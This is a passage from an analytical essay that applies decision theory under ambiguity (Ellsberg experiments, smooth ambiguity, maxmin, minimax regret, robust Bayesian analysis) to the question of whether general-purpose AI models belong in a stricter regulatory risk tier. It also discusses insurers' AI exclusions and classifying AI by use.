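The first urn held five balls of each colour, and the second held an unknown mixture. In the main experiment, 104 subjects could win 2 Canadian dollars per bet. On average they asked $1.06 for the bet on the first urn and $0.88 for the bet on the second. Another 38 subjects played for $20 and asked an average of $8.37 for the first bet and $6.66 for the second. Unknown odds lowered the average price by 17% when the prize was $2 and by 20% when it was $20.

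Halevy's other two urns had random contents with known odds. In one, a ticket numbered from 0 to 10 set the number of red balls. In the other, the balls were equally likely to be all red or all black. Multiplying the probabilities gives a one-half chance of winning either bet, the same as for the first urn. Yet subjects in the main experiment asked only $0.93 and $0.95 for these bets. Of the 23 people across both groups who priced the three known-odds urns alike, 22 also gave the ambiguous one the same price. Only six of the other 119 were indifferent to ambiguity.

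Part of the ambiguity premium may come from trouble with two-stage gambles, which looks more like a mistake than a considered attitude, and that is a problem for anyone who wants to base policy on the premium. In the $2 group, 21% of subjects who had taken an advanced mathematics course priced every bet at exactly its expected value, compared with 10% of the others. However, *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policymakers, found that most subjects handled two-stage odds correctly when the odds were objective and simple. The link with ambiguity was much stronger when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective, so bad arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole premium.

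Halevy's subjects also fitted different theories of choice, so an average across them would describe few of them. He classified 58 of the 142 as fitting a family of theories that includes the smooth model, 58 as fitting a rival theory of two-stage gambles, and 25 as following ordinary expected utility. Only one fitted maxmin, in the version where people treat known two-stage odds correctly.

### Whose attitude should a regulator use?

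Officials' jobs may distort their own attitudes to ambiguity, which would be the simplest basis for setting *a*. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) cites evidence that people avoid ambiguity more when they know that others will scrutinise their decisions, and adds that managers may fear for their careers if a company fails. An official who expects blame for a visible harm, but not for delaying a useful product, has a similar reason to set *a* too high.

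The public bears both the harms and the burden of caution, so there is a better case for basing *a* on its attitude, but that attitude is hard to measure. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked economically sophisticated subjects, including professional actuaries, to price insurance both as consumers and as firms. Subjects in both roles were averse to ambiguity when losses were unlikely. Their aversion weakened as losses became more likely, and those acting as consumers preferred ambiguity when the probability of loss was high. Those acting as firms were more averse throughout. A survey about rare disasters would therefore suggest a higher *a* than one about common mishaps.

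A legislature could instead set *a* openly, after debating a question such as this one. Suppose an option is worth 0 if one report is right and 100 if another is, and the reports are equally plausible. What certain value would be just as good? Someone with no aversion to ambiguity would answer 50. An *a* of 0.005 means an answer of about 44, and an *a* of 0.01 means an answer of about 38. In the example, the two tiers tie at about 41, so the choice of tier depends on whether the answer is above or below 41.

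An answer of 41 is 18% below 50, which is close to the discounts that Halevy found. This similarity does not show that the public's attitude is near the tie, because the meaning of *a* depends on the size of the stakes. If people valued money in proportion to its amount and had a constant *a*, raising the prize from $2 to $20 would have raised the percentage discount sharply, but the discount barely changed. A regulator therefore cannot use bets this small to determine what *a* should be when the units are lives or billions of dollars.

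### Epstein's objection

There is a deeper doubt about carrying attitudes from the laboratory to policy. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, argues that the model does not separate attitude from ambiguity in the way this would require. In his thought experiment, a first urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 have the label *r* and the other 60 have the label *b* or *g* in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and its label decides the contents of a second urn:

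| Label drawn | Second urn |
|---|---|
| *r* | one red, one blue, one green |
| *b* | one red, two blue |
| *g* | one red, two green |

The player bets on the colour of a ball from the second urn. Suppose the player learns that the first urn holds at least 20 balls with each of the uncertain labels. There is now less ambiguity, so a bet on blue should be worth more. But the situation is still just as symmetrical, and the player still gives each label a one-third chance. If each label corresponds to one prior, the weights in μ have not changed, so only a change in φ can explain the higher value. Yet φ is supposed to be a fixed trait of the player. Epstein concludes that measuring φ in one setting and using it in another is unjustified. He accepts a narrower comparison, between two people who share the same beliefs and differ only in φ.

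He has a related complaint about bets on the label itself. The first urn is just like Ellsberg's, so people should avoid its unknown odds too. The model rules this out because it assumes ordinary expected utility for bets on which prior is correct.

In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji reply that Epstein described the possibilities in too little detail. The player has information about the contents of the first urn, so the list of priors should contain one for each mixture it might hold. Learning that there are at least 20 of each label then rules out the most lopsided mixtures, which changes μ, while φ can stay the same. With the fuller list, the model also predicts aversion to ambiguity in bets on the label. Epstein had anticipated this reply and objected that nobody could test the assumption about such bets if the first urn exists only in the player's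 imagination. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that people can test it wherever both urns are real. Denti and Pomatto's *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (2022) derives the formula from choices among ordinary options, with special attention to people who believe that data could reveal the true probability.

The reply handles the urn example, but it also shows how much the choice of tier depends on how a regulator lists the priors. Suppose long experience had shown that two in seven products of this kind have a 0.30 probability of harmful use, and the other five a probability of 0.02. The weights would then be real frequencies. Klibanoff and colleagues treat a case like this, where the player knows exactly what the first urn holds, as ordinary risk. The regulator would therefore add no premium and would choose the standard tier.

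A premium is therefore justified only if the weights are judgements that the regulator does not fully trust. Yet the formula treats them as exact, and small changes can reverse the result. At *a* = 0.01, lowering the weight on the pessimistic report from 2/7 to 1/7 puts the standard tier ahead by 66.2 to 53.5. Part of that change comes from a lower average probability, but nobody could tell from two conflicting reports which weight is correct. This seems a more serious problem for a regulator than the paradox.

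### How insurers charge for ambiguity

In surveys, insurers add a surcharge when they price poorly understood risks. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an actuary who priced a $100,000 loss with a 35% probability. The actuary quoted the expected loss of $35,000 when the probability was well established. When it was ambiguous, the actuary multiplied that figure by 1.25 and quoted $43,750, writing "Conf factor" beside the sum.

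Underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price, responded in the same way. One scenario was an underground storage tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. The average response implied a premium of $17,500 when experts agreed on the probability and $27,000 when they disagreed widely. When the size of the loss was also uncertain, the premium rose to $32,300.

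Actuaries added the largest surcharge when pricing a warranty on 100,000 computer parts that would either all fail or all survive. The stated chance of failure was 1%. When that figure was ambiguous, their median premium equalled the expected loss at a failure chance of about 11%. Between 14 and 22 actuaries answered each version of the question.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and the response rate was only 40% among actuaries, 19% among underwriters and 9% among reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Competition might also force real premiums below what an underwriter would like to charge.

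Even if the figures are accurate, an insurer's reasons for adding a surcharge apply only partly to a regulator. A large claim can bankrupt an insurer, and customers who know more about their risks than the insurer does may buy cover because it is too cheap. A government that misclassifies a chatbot faces neither problem. A surcharge also moves money from the customer to the insurer, while the delay and paperwork from a higher risk tier benefit nobody.

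Kunreuther and colleagues warn that the actuary, the underwriter and the reinsurer may each add something for ambiguity without knowing that the others have done so. The same could happen in the tier example. If the experts raised their estimate to 0.10 out of caution, a regulator who then applied an ambiguity premium would be counting the same uncertainty twice.

Some ambiguity leads reinsurers to refuse cover instead of charging more. Reinsurers told Kunreuther and colleagues that they would probably cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, at a higher premium. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact or could not tell how good their information was. The cases they would probably cover resemble ambiguity about listed uses, while those they tended to refuse are closer to the problem of unlisted uses, for which the smooth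 model has no weight to apply.

### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Insurers have so far often refused to cover AI risks. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three further exclusions from ISO, which writes standard policy wording and is owned by the data company Verisk. Insurers can add these to general liability policies to remove cover for injury or damage arising out of generative AI.

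The ISO exclusions took effect in January 2026. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, they define generative AI as any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses. The definition depends on the technology and not on how the customer uses it, so a clinic's medical chatbot and a florist's slogan writer would both fall under it. This makes the exclusions the nearest commercial counterpart to a strict default for general-purpose AI.

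*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that 2,369 generative AI exclusion records were in force by August and that no state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. But in September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market split on coverage, with no clear standard. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expected some insurers to cover AI for an extra premium, partly because broad exclusions would make their policies less attractive.

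The exclusions may reflect more than ambiguity. Insurance Journal also cites a study by the broker Gallagher, which found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. An insurer could respond to that trend without especially disliking unknown probabilities. And refusing to insure a product is a much smaller step than placing it in the high tier, since its owner can still release it and bear the risk.

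### Bank capital

Financial regulators already require companies to hold capital against losses. *How AI Challenges Prudential Regulation* (Wang, 2024) explains that the more uncertain an institution is about its risks, the more capital it generally needs. Under the Solvency II insurance rules, for example, an insurer must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% probability of covering its losses over a year. Banks must similarly predict the distribution of their loan losses, which they can do fairly well because they have many borrowers and long records.

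This is a graded surcharge, but mostly for risk in the narrow sense, where the company can estimate the distribution of losses. Wang considers cases where it cannot, and argues that an AI model may predict losses accurately but give no reliable margin of error. A regulator might want an extra capital buffer for such models, but nobody knows how to calculate it, and a very safe buffer could make useful innovations uneconomic.

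Capital rules are a good precedent for charging more when measured uncertainty is larger. But a regulator of general-purpose AI is unsure how wide the range of estimates is or how to weight the estimates within it, and capital rules offer little help with that.

### A graded surcharge and a stepped law

Premiums and capital requirements can rise by any amount, but a product in the example is in one tier or the other. The general-purpose model has ordinary duties at an *a* of 0.007 and every strict duty at 0.008. The charge rises gradually, but a small change in the regulator's attitude affects the product's treatment only when it reaches the tie.

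Suppose a middle tier imposes half of the extra duties, with half the cost and half the protection. Its value is then −170 if the use is harmful and 80 if it is benign. If the probability of harm were known, this tier could never beat both of the others, because its expected value would always be halfway between theirs. Under maxmin it would lose to the high tier, scoring 5 against 30. But under the smooth model, it is the best choice for values of *a* from about 0.006 to just under 0.011. At *a* = 0.0075, for example, it is worth 51.0 and the other two are worth 49.4 each.

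Moderate aversion to ambiguity supports moderate duties more readily than it supports a strict default. The AI Act has no tier of moderate duties for systems, since its transparency duties cover only particular functions. A legislature could add one, or keep two tiers and vary particular duties, such as how much testing is required before release or how often incident reports are due.

Either approach works only if some of the extra duties give a roughly proportionate share of the protection. If half of them prevented only a quarter of the harm that the full set prevents, the middle tier would be worth about 42 at *a* = 0.0075, and the regulator would do better with either of the original two tiers.

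## The case for testing the decision against many estimates

Maxmin and the smooth model both combine the plausible estimates into one score for each tier, so a regulator has to decide how cautious to be before knowing whether that choice affects the result. The regulator can instead start by working out which tier is better under each estimate. Sometimes the same tier is better under all of them, and then nobody needs to settle which estimate is right.

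### Robust Bayesian analysis

Statisticians call this *robust Bayesian analysis*. An ordinary Bayesian analysis uses a single prior, and a bad prior can ruin it. *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2023) quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that an analysis may satisfy the axioms of rational choice and still be terrible in practice. The robust version repeats the calculation for every prior in a set. One way to describe the set is to give each event a lower and an upper probability, an approach the statistician Peter Walley developed at length in 1991. In the tier example, the lower and upper probabilities of harmful use are 0.02 and 0.30.

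The standard tier's lead over the high tier is 40 − 300*p*. It shrinks steadily as *p* rises, so the regulator needs to check only the two ends of a range.

| Range of *p* | Standard tier's lead at the lower end | Standard tier's lead at the upper end | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.12 | 34 | 4 | Standard on every estimate |
| 0.02 to 0.30 | 34 | −50 | Depends on the estimate |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | −5 | −50 | High on every estimate |

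The general-purpose model's range contains the switching point of 0.133, so the ranking of the tiers is not robust. This depends on where the range lies, not on how wide it is. A much narrower range of 0.12 to 0.15 would still leave the choice open, whereas a range of 0.14 to 0.90 would settle it in favour of the high tier. Not knowing a product's uses therefore affects the choice of tier only if plausible estimates fall on both sides of the switching point.

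Even when the analysis does not find a best option, it can rule out bad ones. Suppose the regulator could also ban the model, and that a ban is worth 0 because it removes both the harm and the benefit. The high tier is worth at least 30 on every estimate in the range, so the regulator can rule out the ban without knowing *p*. *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) gives the example of a farmer who knows the likely yields of two crops but not their prices. Planting soy beats leaving the field empty at every plausible price, so the farmer should plant something, but whether corn or soy is better depends on the prices.

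Manski eliminates an option only if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, whichever plausible prior is correct. This test is stricter than requiring a higher expected value. The regulator could not eliminate even the ban under it, because a loss of 40 is possible under the high tier but not under the ban.

All the priors also cover the same list of possibilities, as Dominitz and Manski point out in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), so a robust result may not hold for a use that isn't on the list.

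### When the estimates disagree

Regulators often have to act on results that are not robust. Weisbach's *Introduction* (2015) to a journal issue on law and deep uncertainty describes the American limit on arsenic in drinking water. Nobody knows how harmful arsenic is at low doses, and finding out would require too large a sample. A strict limit would pass a cost-benefit test if low doses are toxic and might fail if they are harmless, but the Environmental Protection Agency must still set a limit.

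A regulator in this position can at least report the disagreement. In the tier example, it would report that the standard tier is better by up to 34 if *p* is below 0.133, and that the high tier is better by up to 50 if *p* is above that. The alternative is to publish one firm prediction that rests on assumptions nobody can defend. Manski has long criticised this practice, which he calls *incredible certitude*.

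Knowing which estimate causes the disagreement also helps. The regulator may be unsure about the cost of strict duties as well as the probability of harm. In the example, those duties waste 40 when the use is benign. That figure would have to fall to about 5 for the high tier to be the better choice across the whole range, or rise to about 111 for the standard tier to be. A moderate error in the cost estimate would not change the result, so the regulator should concentrate on estimating the probability of harm.

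Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a way to break down such a range. They write about missing data, which they doubt current AI methods will handle better than people do, and they do not discuss regulation. But a regulator who cannot see all of a product's uses has missing data too. Suppose the regulator can examine 72% of the uses, and the harmful ones among them amount to 2% of all uses. The total harmful share is then 0.02 if none of the unseen 28% are harmful and 0.30 if all of them are, which is the range in the example. A larger sample of the same kind would not narrow the range, because the same proportion of uses would remain unseen.

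To narrow the range, the regulator needs either a different kind of data, which may not be worth the price, or an assumption about the unseen uses. Researchers with missing data commonly assume that the unseen cases resemble the visible ones. That would make the harmful share about 0.028 and favour the standard tier, but the assumption is doubtful here because people have good reason to hide harmful uses. A weaker assumption, that at most 40% of the unseen uses are harmful, would also be enough to favour the standard tier, since it lowers the upper limit of the harmful share to 0.132.

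Manski's *law of decreasing credibility* holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. A regulator should therefore look for the weakest assumption that settles the choice. Here, the two sides would only have to argue about whether more than 40% of the unseen uses are harmful, a much narrower dispute than one about the dangers of general-purpose AI. Dominitz and Manski add that the regulator will eliminate options that deserve consideration if the range of estimates is too narrow, and will keep options that don't deserve it if the range is too wide because it ignores credible information.

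If plausible estimates still favour different tiers, the regulator needs a further rule for choosing between them. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option when another is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes choosing among the remaining options as the fundamentally hard part.

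### Bewley's rule and the existing default

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed that people in this position prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every prior in the set. Under his rule, they leave the status quo only for an option they prefer to it.

If the law already puts the general-purpose model in the standard tier, the model stays there, because moving it to the high tier would be worse by 34 at a probability of 0.02. If the law already puts it in the high tier, it also stays there, because moving it to the standard tier would be worse by 50 at a probability of 0.30. The model's tier therefore depends on the existing default. The invoice-sorting tool has a single probability of 0.10, so it would end up in the standard tier from either starting point.

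The AI Act leaves general-purpose systems outside the high-risk category by default, and Bewley's rule would keep them outside it. If the stricter draft of May 2022 had become law, the same rule and evidence would now support keeping the high-risk duties it imposed almost by default.

People can also disagree about what the status quo is. A provider may say it is the current law, while a critic may say it is the world before the product's release. If keeping the product off the market is worth 0, releasing it in the high tier is better under every estimate in the range, but releasing it in the standard tier is not, because that is worth −20 at a probability of 0.30. With the critic's starting point, Bewley's rule would permit release only in the high tier.

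Medical research offers a comparison. Manski describes an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19, in which 19 of 99 patients on the drugs died within 28 days, compared with 25 of 100 on standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers reported no benefit. Manski objects that requiring statistical significance puts the burden of proof on the new treatment. He and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that, for a trial of this design, choosing the treatment with the better results has a much smaller worst-case shortfall from the best choice than relying on a significance test. Keeping the default, standard care, turned out to be right in this case, since the much larger RECOVERY trial later found no benefit from the drugs, but a rule that favours the default will also reject some improvements.

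There are good reasons to respect an existing law, such as the cost of changing it and the plans companies have based on it. But these reasons do not help a legislature decide what the default should be in the first place.

### Minimax regret

L. J. Savage, the author of the sure-thing principle, suggested a rule that treats the options symmetrically. In 1951 he reviewed a book by the statistician Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin, and criticised the rule's pessimism. Savage's alternative became known as *minimax regret*. The *regret* of an option is the amount by which it falls short of the best available option, and someone who follows the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. With a set of priors *C*, the largest regret of an option *f* is:

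R(f) = max over P in C of (max over g of E_P[u(g)] − E_P[u(f)])

Here *g* stands for any available option, and the other symbols mean the same as in the maxmin formula. The tier example gives these figures:

| Probability of harmful use | Best available value | Regret of the standard tier | Regret of the high tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92 | 0 | 34 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| 2/15 | 46.7 | 0 | 0 |
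| 0.30 | 30 | 50 | 0 |

The standard tier's largest regret is 50 and the high tier's is 34, so minimax regret favours the high tier. Maxmin does too, but the two rules disagree if the upper limit falls to 0.20. Maxmin still favours the high tier, whose worst case is 40, compared with 20 for the standard tier. Minimax regret favours the standard tier, because its largest regret falls to 20 while the high tier's remains 34. The rules differ because regret includes the benefits that would be lost under strict duties if harmful use turned out to be rare.

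In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) defends minimax regret as a rule for public policy. He argues that governments often have no credible basis for choosing a single prior. They can still calculate the furthest each policy might fall short of the best one, which is its maximum regret. A policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best whatever the truth turns out to be. He doesn't claim that rationality requires the rule. In his 2008 paper he accepts any choice that passes his dominance test, and he offers expected utility, maxmin and minimax regret as options.

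When there are two tiers and the value of each is linear in *p*, minimax regret always picks the same tier as α-maxmin with equal weights, because both are equivalent to setting *p* to the midpoint of its range. The experts' best estimate of 0.10 therefore does not affect the choice. That suits a regulator if the estimate is a guess, but it wastes information if the estimate rests on evidence.

Dominitz and Manski suggest a compromise in their 2026 paper. A decision-maker gives each possibility a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, according to how fully it belongs on the list, and multiplies the regret of each choice under that possibility by that number. Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to one. Suppose the range comes from two reports, and the regulator gives the optimistic one a degree of 1 and the pessimistic one a degree of 0.6. The standard tier's largest regret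 drops from 50 to 30, below the high tier's 34, so the regulator would choose the standard tier. The regulator would have to justify using 0.6, since anything above 0.68 would favour the high tier.

### Putting a share of deployments in the high tier

A regulator may be able to reduce the maximum regret further by applying strict duties to some deployments of a product and not others. *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) illustrates this with an imaginary disease, x-pox. One of two treatments saves everyone who takes it, the other saves nobody, and no one knows which is which. Giving everyone the same treatment would save either the whole population or none of it, whereas giving each treatment to half the population saves exactly half and so halves the maximum regret.

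In the tier example, let *s* be the share of deployments in the high tier. If *p* is 0.02, these deployments are in the wrong tier, and the average regret is 34*s*. If *p* is 0.30, the others are in the wrong tier, and the average regret is 50(1 − *s*). Raising *s* increases the first figure and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

34*s* = 50(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 50/84, or about 0.595

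The regulator should therefore put about 60% of deployments in the high tier. The largest regret is then about 20, compared with 34 if every deployment is in the high tier. Manski (2022) shows in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that minimax regret always favours some mixture when there are two options and either might be better. The same formula applies if the regulator instead puts the whole product in the high tier with 60% probability, but the whole product could then end up in the wrong tier. Expected value gives no reason to split deployments unless the tiers tie, and maxmin gives none here because both tiers do worst at the same probability.

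The calculation assumes that value is linear in the share of deployments placed in the high tier, so a product with 60% of its deployments there has 60% of that tier's value plus 40% of the standard tier's. This assumption fails if one unprotected deployment can do nearly all the damage, as with instructions for a weapon, or if people who intend harm can move to deployments in the standard tier. If they all moved, the high tier's strict duties would burden only benign users. At a probability of 0.30, the split would then be worth about −44, which is worse than putting every deployment in the standard tier.

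Costs may not be linear either. Under the AI Act, conformity assessment and technical documentation apply to a whole system, so a provider would bear much of their cost even if the high tier covered few deployments. Running two sets of rules also adds a cost, and in the example the split stops being worthwhile if that cost exceeds about 14. If social welfare rises with average value along a curve instead of a straight line, some split is still best under minimax regret when there are only two options, but Manski shows that the best share can change.

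Manski's proposal for medicines suggests how a partial tier could work. The US Food and Drug Administration either approves or rejects a new drug after clinical trials. Manski would let it permit limited sales while longer trials continued, and adjust the limit as evidence arrived. In one of his numerical examples, patients on the existing treatment live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years, and nobody knows anything about the new treatment. A planner using minimax regret would first give the new treatment to 30% of patients. Because its results turn out to be good, the share reaches 98% in the fourth year and 100% in the fifth.

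For a general-purpose model, a regulator could select 60% of a provider's business customers at random and require identity checks, usage logs and human review for their deployments. The other 40% would have ordinary duties. The strict duties suit a partial tier because their cost depends on how many deployments they cover. If later evidence lowered the upper limit on *p* to 0.20, the best share of customers to select would fall to 37%, and below 0.133 the strict duties would end.

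Customers selected for strict duties could object that their competitors have an unfair advantage. Manski has met similar resistance to splitting patients between medical treatments. He answers that everyone has the same chance of getting each treatment, but acknowledges that identical people end up being treated differently. He also leaves open how partial approval would affect the incentive to develop new drugs, and the same question would arise for AI.

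### Irrelevant options

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff raised what became the best-known objection to minimax regret, that adding an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. To see this in the tier example, suppose a legislator proposes an exemption from all duties, worth 125 if the use is benign and −625 if it is harmful.

| | Value at 0.02 | Value at 0.30 | Regret at 0.02 | Regret at 0.30 | Largest regret |
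|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | 110 | −100 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Standard tier | 92 | −20 | 18 | 50 | 50 |
| High tier | 58 | 30 | 52 | 0 | 52 |

The exemption has by far the largest regret, so the regulator rejects it. But including it as an option raises the best available value at 0.02 from 92 to 110, which adds 18 to each tier's regret there. The high tier's largest regret rises from 34 to 52, while the standard tier's remains 50. The regulator therefore switches from the high tier to the standard tier, even though neither tier has changed. Under maxmin, the regulator would still choose the high tier.

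Chernoff thought that no reasonable rule could behave like this, and some modern theorists agree. The economist Amartya Sen replied in 1993 that we can't soundly judge a rule by consistency axioms without considering the context of the decision. Manski argues that consistency across different sets of options is not valuable in itself, and that critics should show that breaking the axiom makes people worse off. He points out that when minimax regret has a unique solution, no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some. If the exemption is a real possibility, the high tier gives up more when harmful use is rare.

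This answer works well for a farmer, whose options depend on the land and seed available, but less well for a regulator, because companies and campaigners can propose options of their own. A company that wanted the standard tier could lobby for an exemption it never expected to get. Manski holds that advice should concern the choice the decision-maker actually faces. This suggests that, as a partial safeguard, the regulator should publish the list of options before anyone calculates their regret, and include only those it has the legal power and intention to consider.

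## The case for classifying by use or capability instead

Every rule for unknown probabilities requires a choice that the evidence does not settle, such as whether to use the top of the probability range or what attitude to take toward ambiguity. Some critics think regulators should not use these rules to pick a tier at all. The main alternative among decision theorists is to act on the best available estimate, however rough. Some legal scholars and technology companies would set the probability aside and classify a model by something observable, either what people do with it or what it can do.

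### Acting on the best estimate

Bayesians use a single probability for each event and choose the option with the highest expected value. A Bayesian regulator puts the general-purpose model in the standard tier along with the invoice-sorting tool because both have a best estimate of 0.10. The width of the range makes no difference, since the experts already considered that the true probability might be as high as 0.30 or as low as 0.02 when they made their estimate.

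Under maxmin, the regulator acts on 0.30 even though the experts think it much too high. A Bayesian would ask why anyone should act on a figure they don't believe. The losses from doing so grow over many decisions. Suppose the regulator classifies 100 models, each with a best estimate of 0.10, and the estimates are right on average. The standard tier yields 6,000 units in total and the high tier 5,000. The regulator can rely on this comparison only if the experts' errors are unrelated. If they have underestimated the misuse of every model for the same reason, the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

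### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

Defenders of maxmin and the smooth model say a reasonable person may dislike unknown odds in themselves. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein disagree. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), they argue that anyone who accepts the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd.

Their working paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), gives an example about sunk costs that also works with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The player can first pay a fee that makes yellow a winning colour. Someone then draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the player bets $100 on red or black.

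At that point the fee is gone and yellow has been ruled out, so the fee should not affect the choice of colour. But given their original preferences, the player plans to pick red without the fee, when choosing between bets I and II, and black with it, when choosing between bets III and IV. A player who keeps to these plans picks a colour according to whether they have spent money they can't get back.

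The player could instead reconsider after the announcement. If the player follows maxmin and updates every prior in the usual way, then once yellow is ruled out, the chance of red is at least one third, while the chance of black could be zero, so the player switches to red. A player who has paid the fee ends up with bet III, which is worth $33 in the worst case, instead of bet IV, which is worth $67. If the player foresees this, it is worth paying up to $33 to avoid hearing the announcement, even though the information is free.

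Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the problem to what these theories call beliefs. In standard economics, only new facts change a person's beliefs. When people are averse to ambiguity, either something other than new facts changes their beliefs, or they expect to interpret future evidence in a way they now reject.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that so many thoughtful people make Ellsberg's choices because they are applying a good habit in the wrong place. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may know more than the other party or be able to rig the result, so wariness is sensible. Nobody can rig the urn once the experimenter has filled it, but people stay wary. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this mistake to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. People who commit that fallacy are usually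 embarrassed when someone explains it.

Savage and others were not embarrassed by their choices in Ellsberg's experiment and kept them after thinking about the conflict. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a choice is rational if people don't regret it after seeing it analyzed. But they think the analysis should include what the choice implies when information arrives in stages, and they doubt that people would still stand by the choice after seeing this.

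Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider caution rational when an opponent can shift the odds. This leaves room for some caution about AI, because criminals look for products with weak safeguards and a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. A Bayesian would express that caution by raising the estimate for products that attract misuse, rather than penalising every product with a wide range. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique also leaves out Bewley's rule and minimax regret, and minimax regret favours the high tier in the example.

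### What a single estimate leaves out

Two replies appeared in the same issue of *Economics and Philosophy* in 2009. Marciano Siniscalchi argued that the strange behaviour reflects an ordinary trade-off. In the urn example, the player might want to make Ellsberg's choices, stick to plans, and ignore outcomes that can no longer happen. The player can do any two of these, but not all three. Bayesians give up Ellsberg's choices, and people who are averse to ambiguity give up one of the others. On this view, paying to avoid the announcement is no more incoherent than leaving a credit card at home before going shopping.

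Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler questioned the use of a single estimate. They argued that when people have too little information, any prior they choose is arbitrary, and admitting this can be more rational than acting as if the prior had a basis. They held that rational choice requires some justification as well as consistency, and that the two can conflict. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys several theories of beliefs that no single prior can express. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede part of the point in their *Rejoinder* (2009), acknowledging that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

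The Bayesian argument shows that a wide range alone doesn't justify strict duties, but its case for the standard tier depends on how reliable the estimate of 0.10 is. If the estimate comes from the records of similar models, the case is strong. If the experts gave a number only because someone asked for one, the case is weak, since an error of just over three percentage points is enough to reverse the result.

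### Classifying by use

A regulator who doesn't trust the estimate could avoid needing one for the whole model. The same model may present little danger in one setting and a lot in another, so a single probability for all its uses hides important differences. For example, an average probability of harmful use of 0.10 could combine a probability of 0.04 in the four fifths of deployments that are ordinary office work with 0.34 in the one fifth that are sensitive, such as screening job applicants.

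| Policy | Office work | Sensitive work | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the standard tier | 84 | −36 | 60 |
| Everything in the high tier | 56 | 26 | 50 |
| Office work standard, sensitive work high | 84 | 26 | 72.4 |

Sorting deployments by use gives a better result than either tier alone, regardless of one's attitude to ambiguity. The example assumes that the regulator can tell the deployments apart. If it recognises only half of the sensitive ones, it gets half of the extra 12.4 units.

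Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make the legal version of this argument in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. AI systems for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help someone make decisions about people, so they raise the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, and lawmakers can write common rules for them. The uses of general-purpose AI don't share a set of concerns in this way. A children's story may contain unsuitable material, a legal draft may expose a client's secrets, and computer code may have security flaws.

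Any rule for the model as a whole has to leave out these details and rely on technical features, such as the model's size or the computation used in training. These are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of the harm from a particular application. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They recommend that regulation target uses and impacts and use technical proxies sparingly.

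The range of tasks a model can do is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Teaching a model to write recipes, translate menus and compose limericks makes it more general but no more dangerous. The drug-discovery model that found thousands of possible chemical weapons did only one task. A tier for unknown uses would still put stricter rules on the recipe-writing model than on the drug-discovery model.

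The organization that deploys a model also knows things that its developer cannot. A hospital knows whether a doctor checks a chatbot's advice before patients see it, and an employer knows whether anyone reads the job applications that its software rejects. Wang and colleagues point out that American regulators were applying employment, credit and housing law to AI well before ChatGPT. Regulators can apply these laws without classifying the software first.

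Industry groups made a similar case in September 2022, while the AI Act was in draft. Ten trade associations led by BSA (2022), which represents business software companies, urged the European Union to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act and concentrate on high-risk uses. They said including it would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI and hurt open-source development. The associations' members stood to bear these duties, and BSA's published summary gives no figures for their cost. But the complaint about impossible duties matches Boine and Rolnick's finding that much of the high-risk regime assumes the provider knows what the product is for.

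*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by AEI, an American think tank that generally favours free markets, also recommends rules for specific applications. It argues that the precautionary approach behind current AI laws developed around older data-analysis systems and does not suit large language models.

### What deployers cannot check

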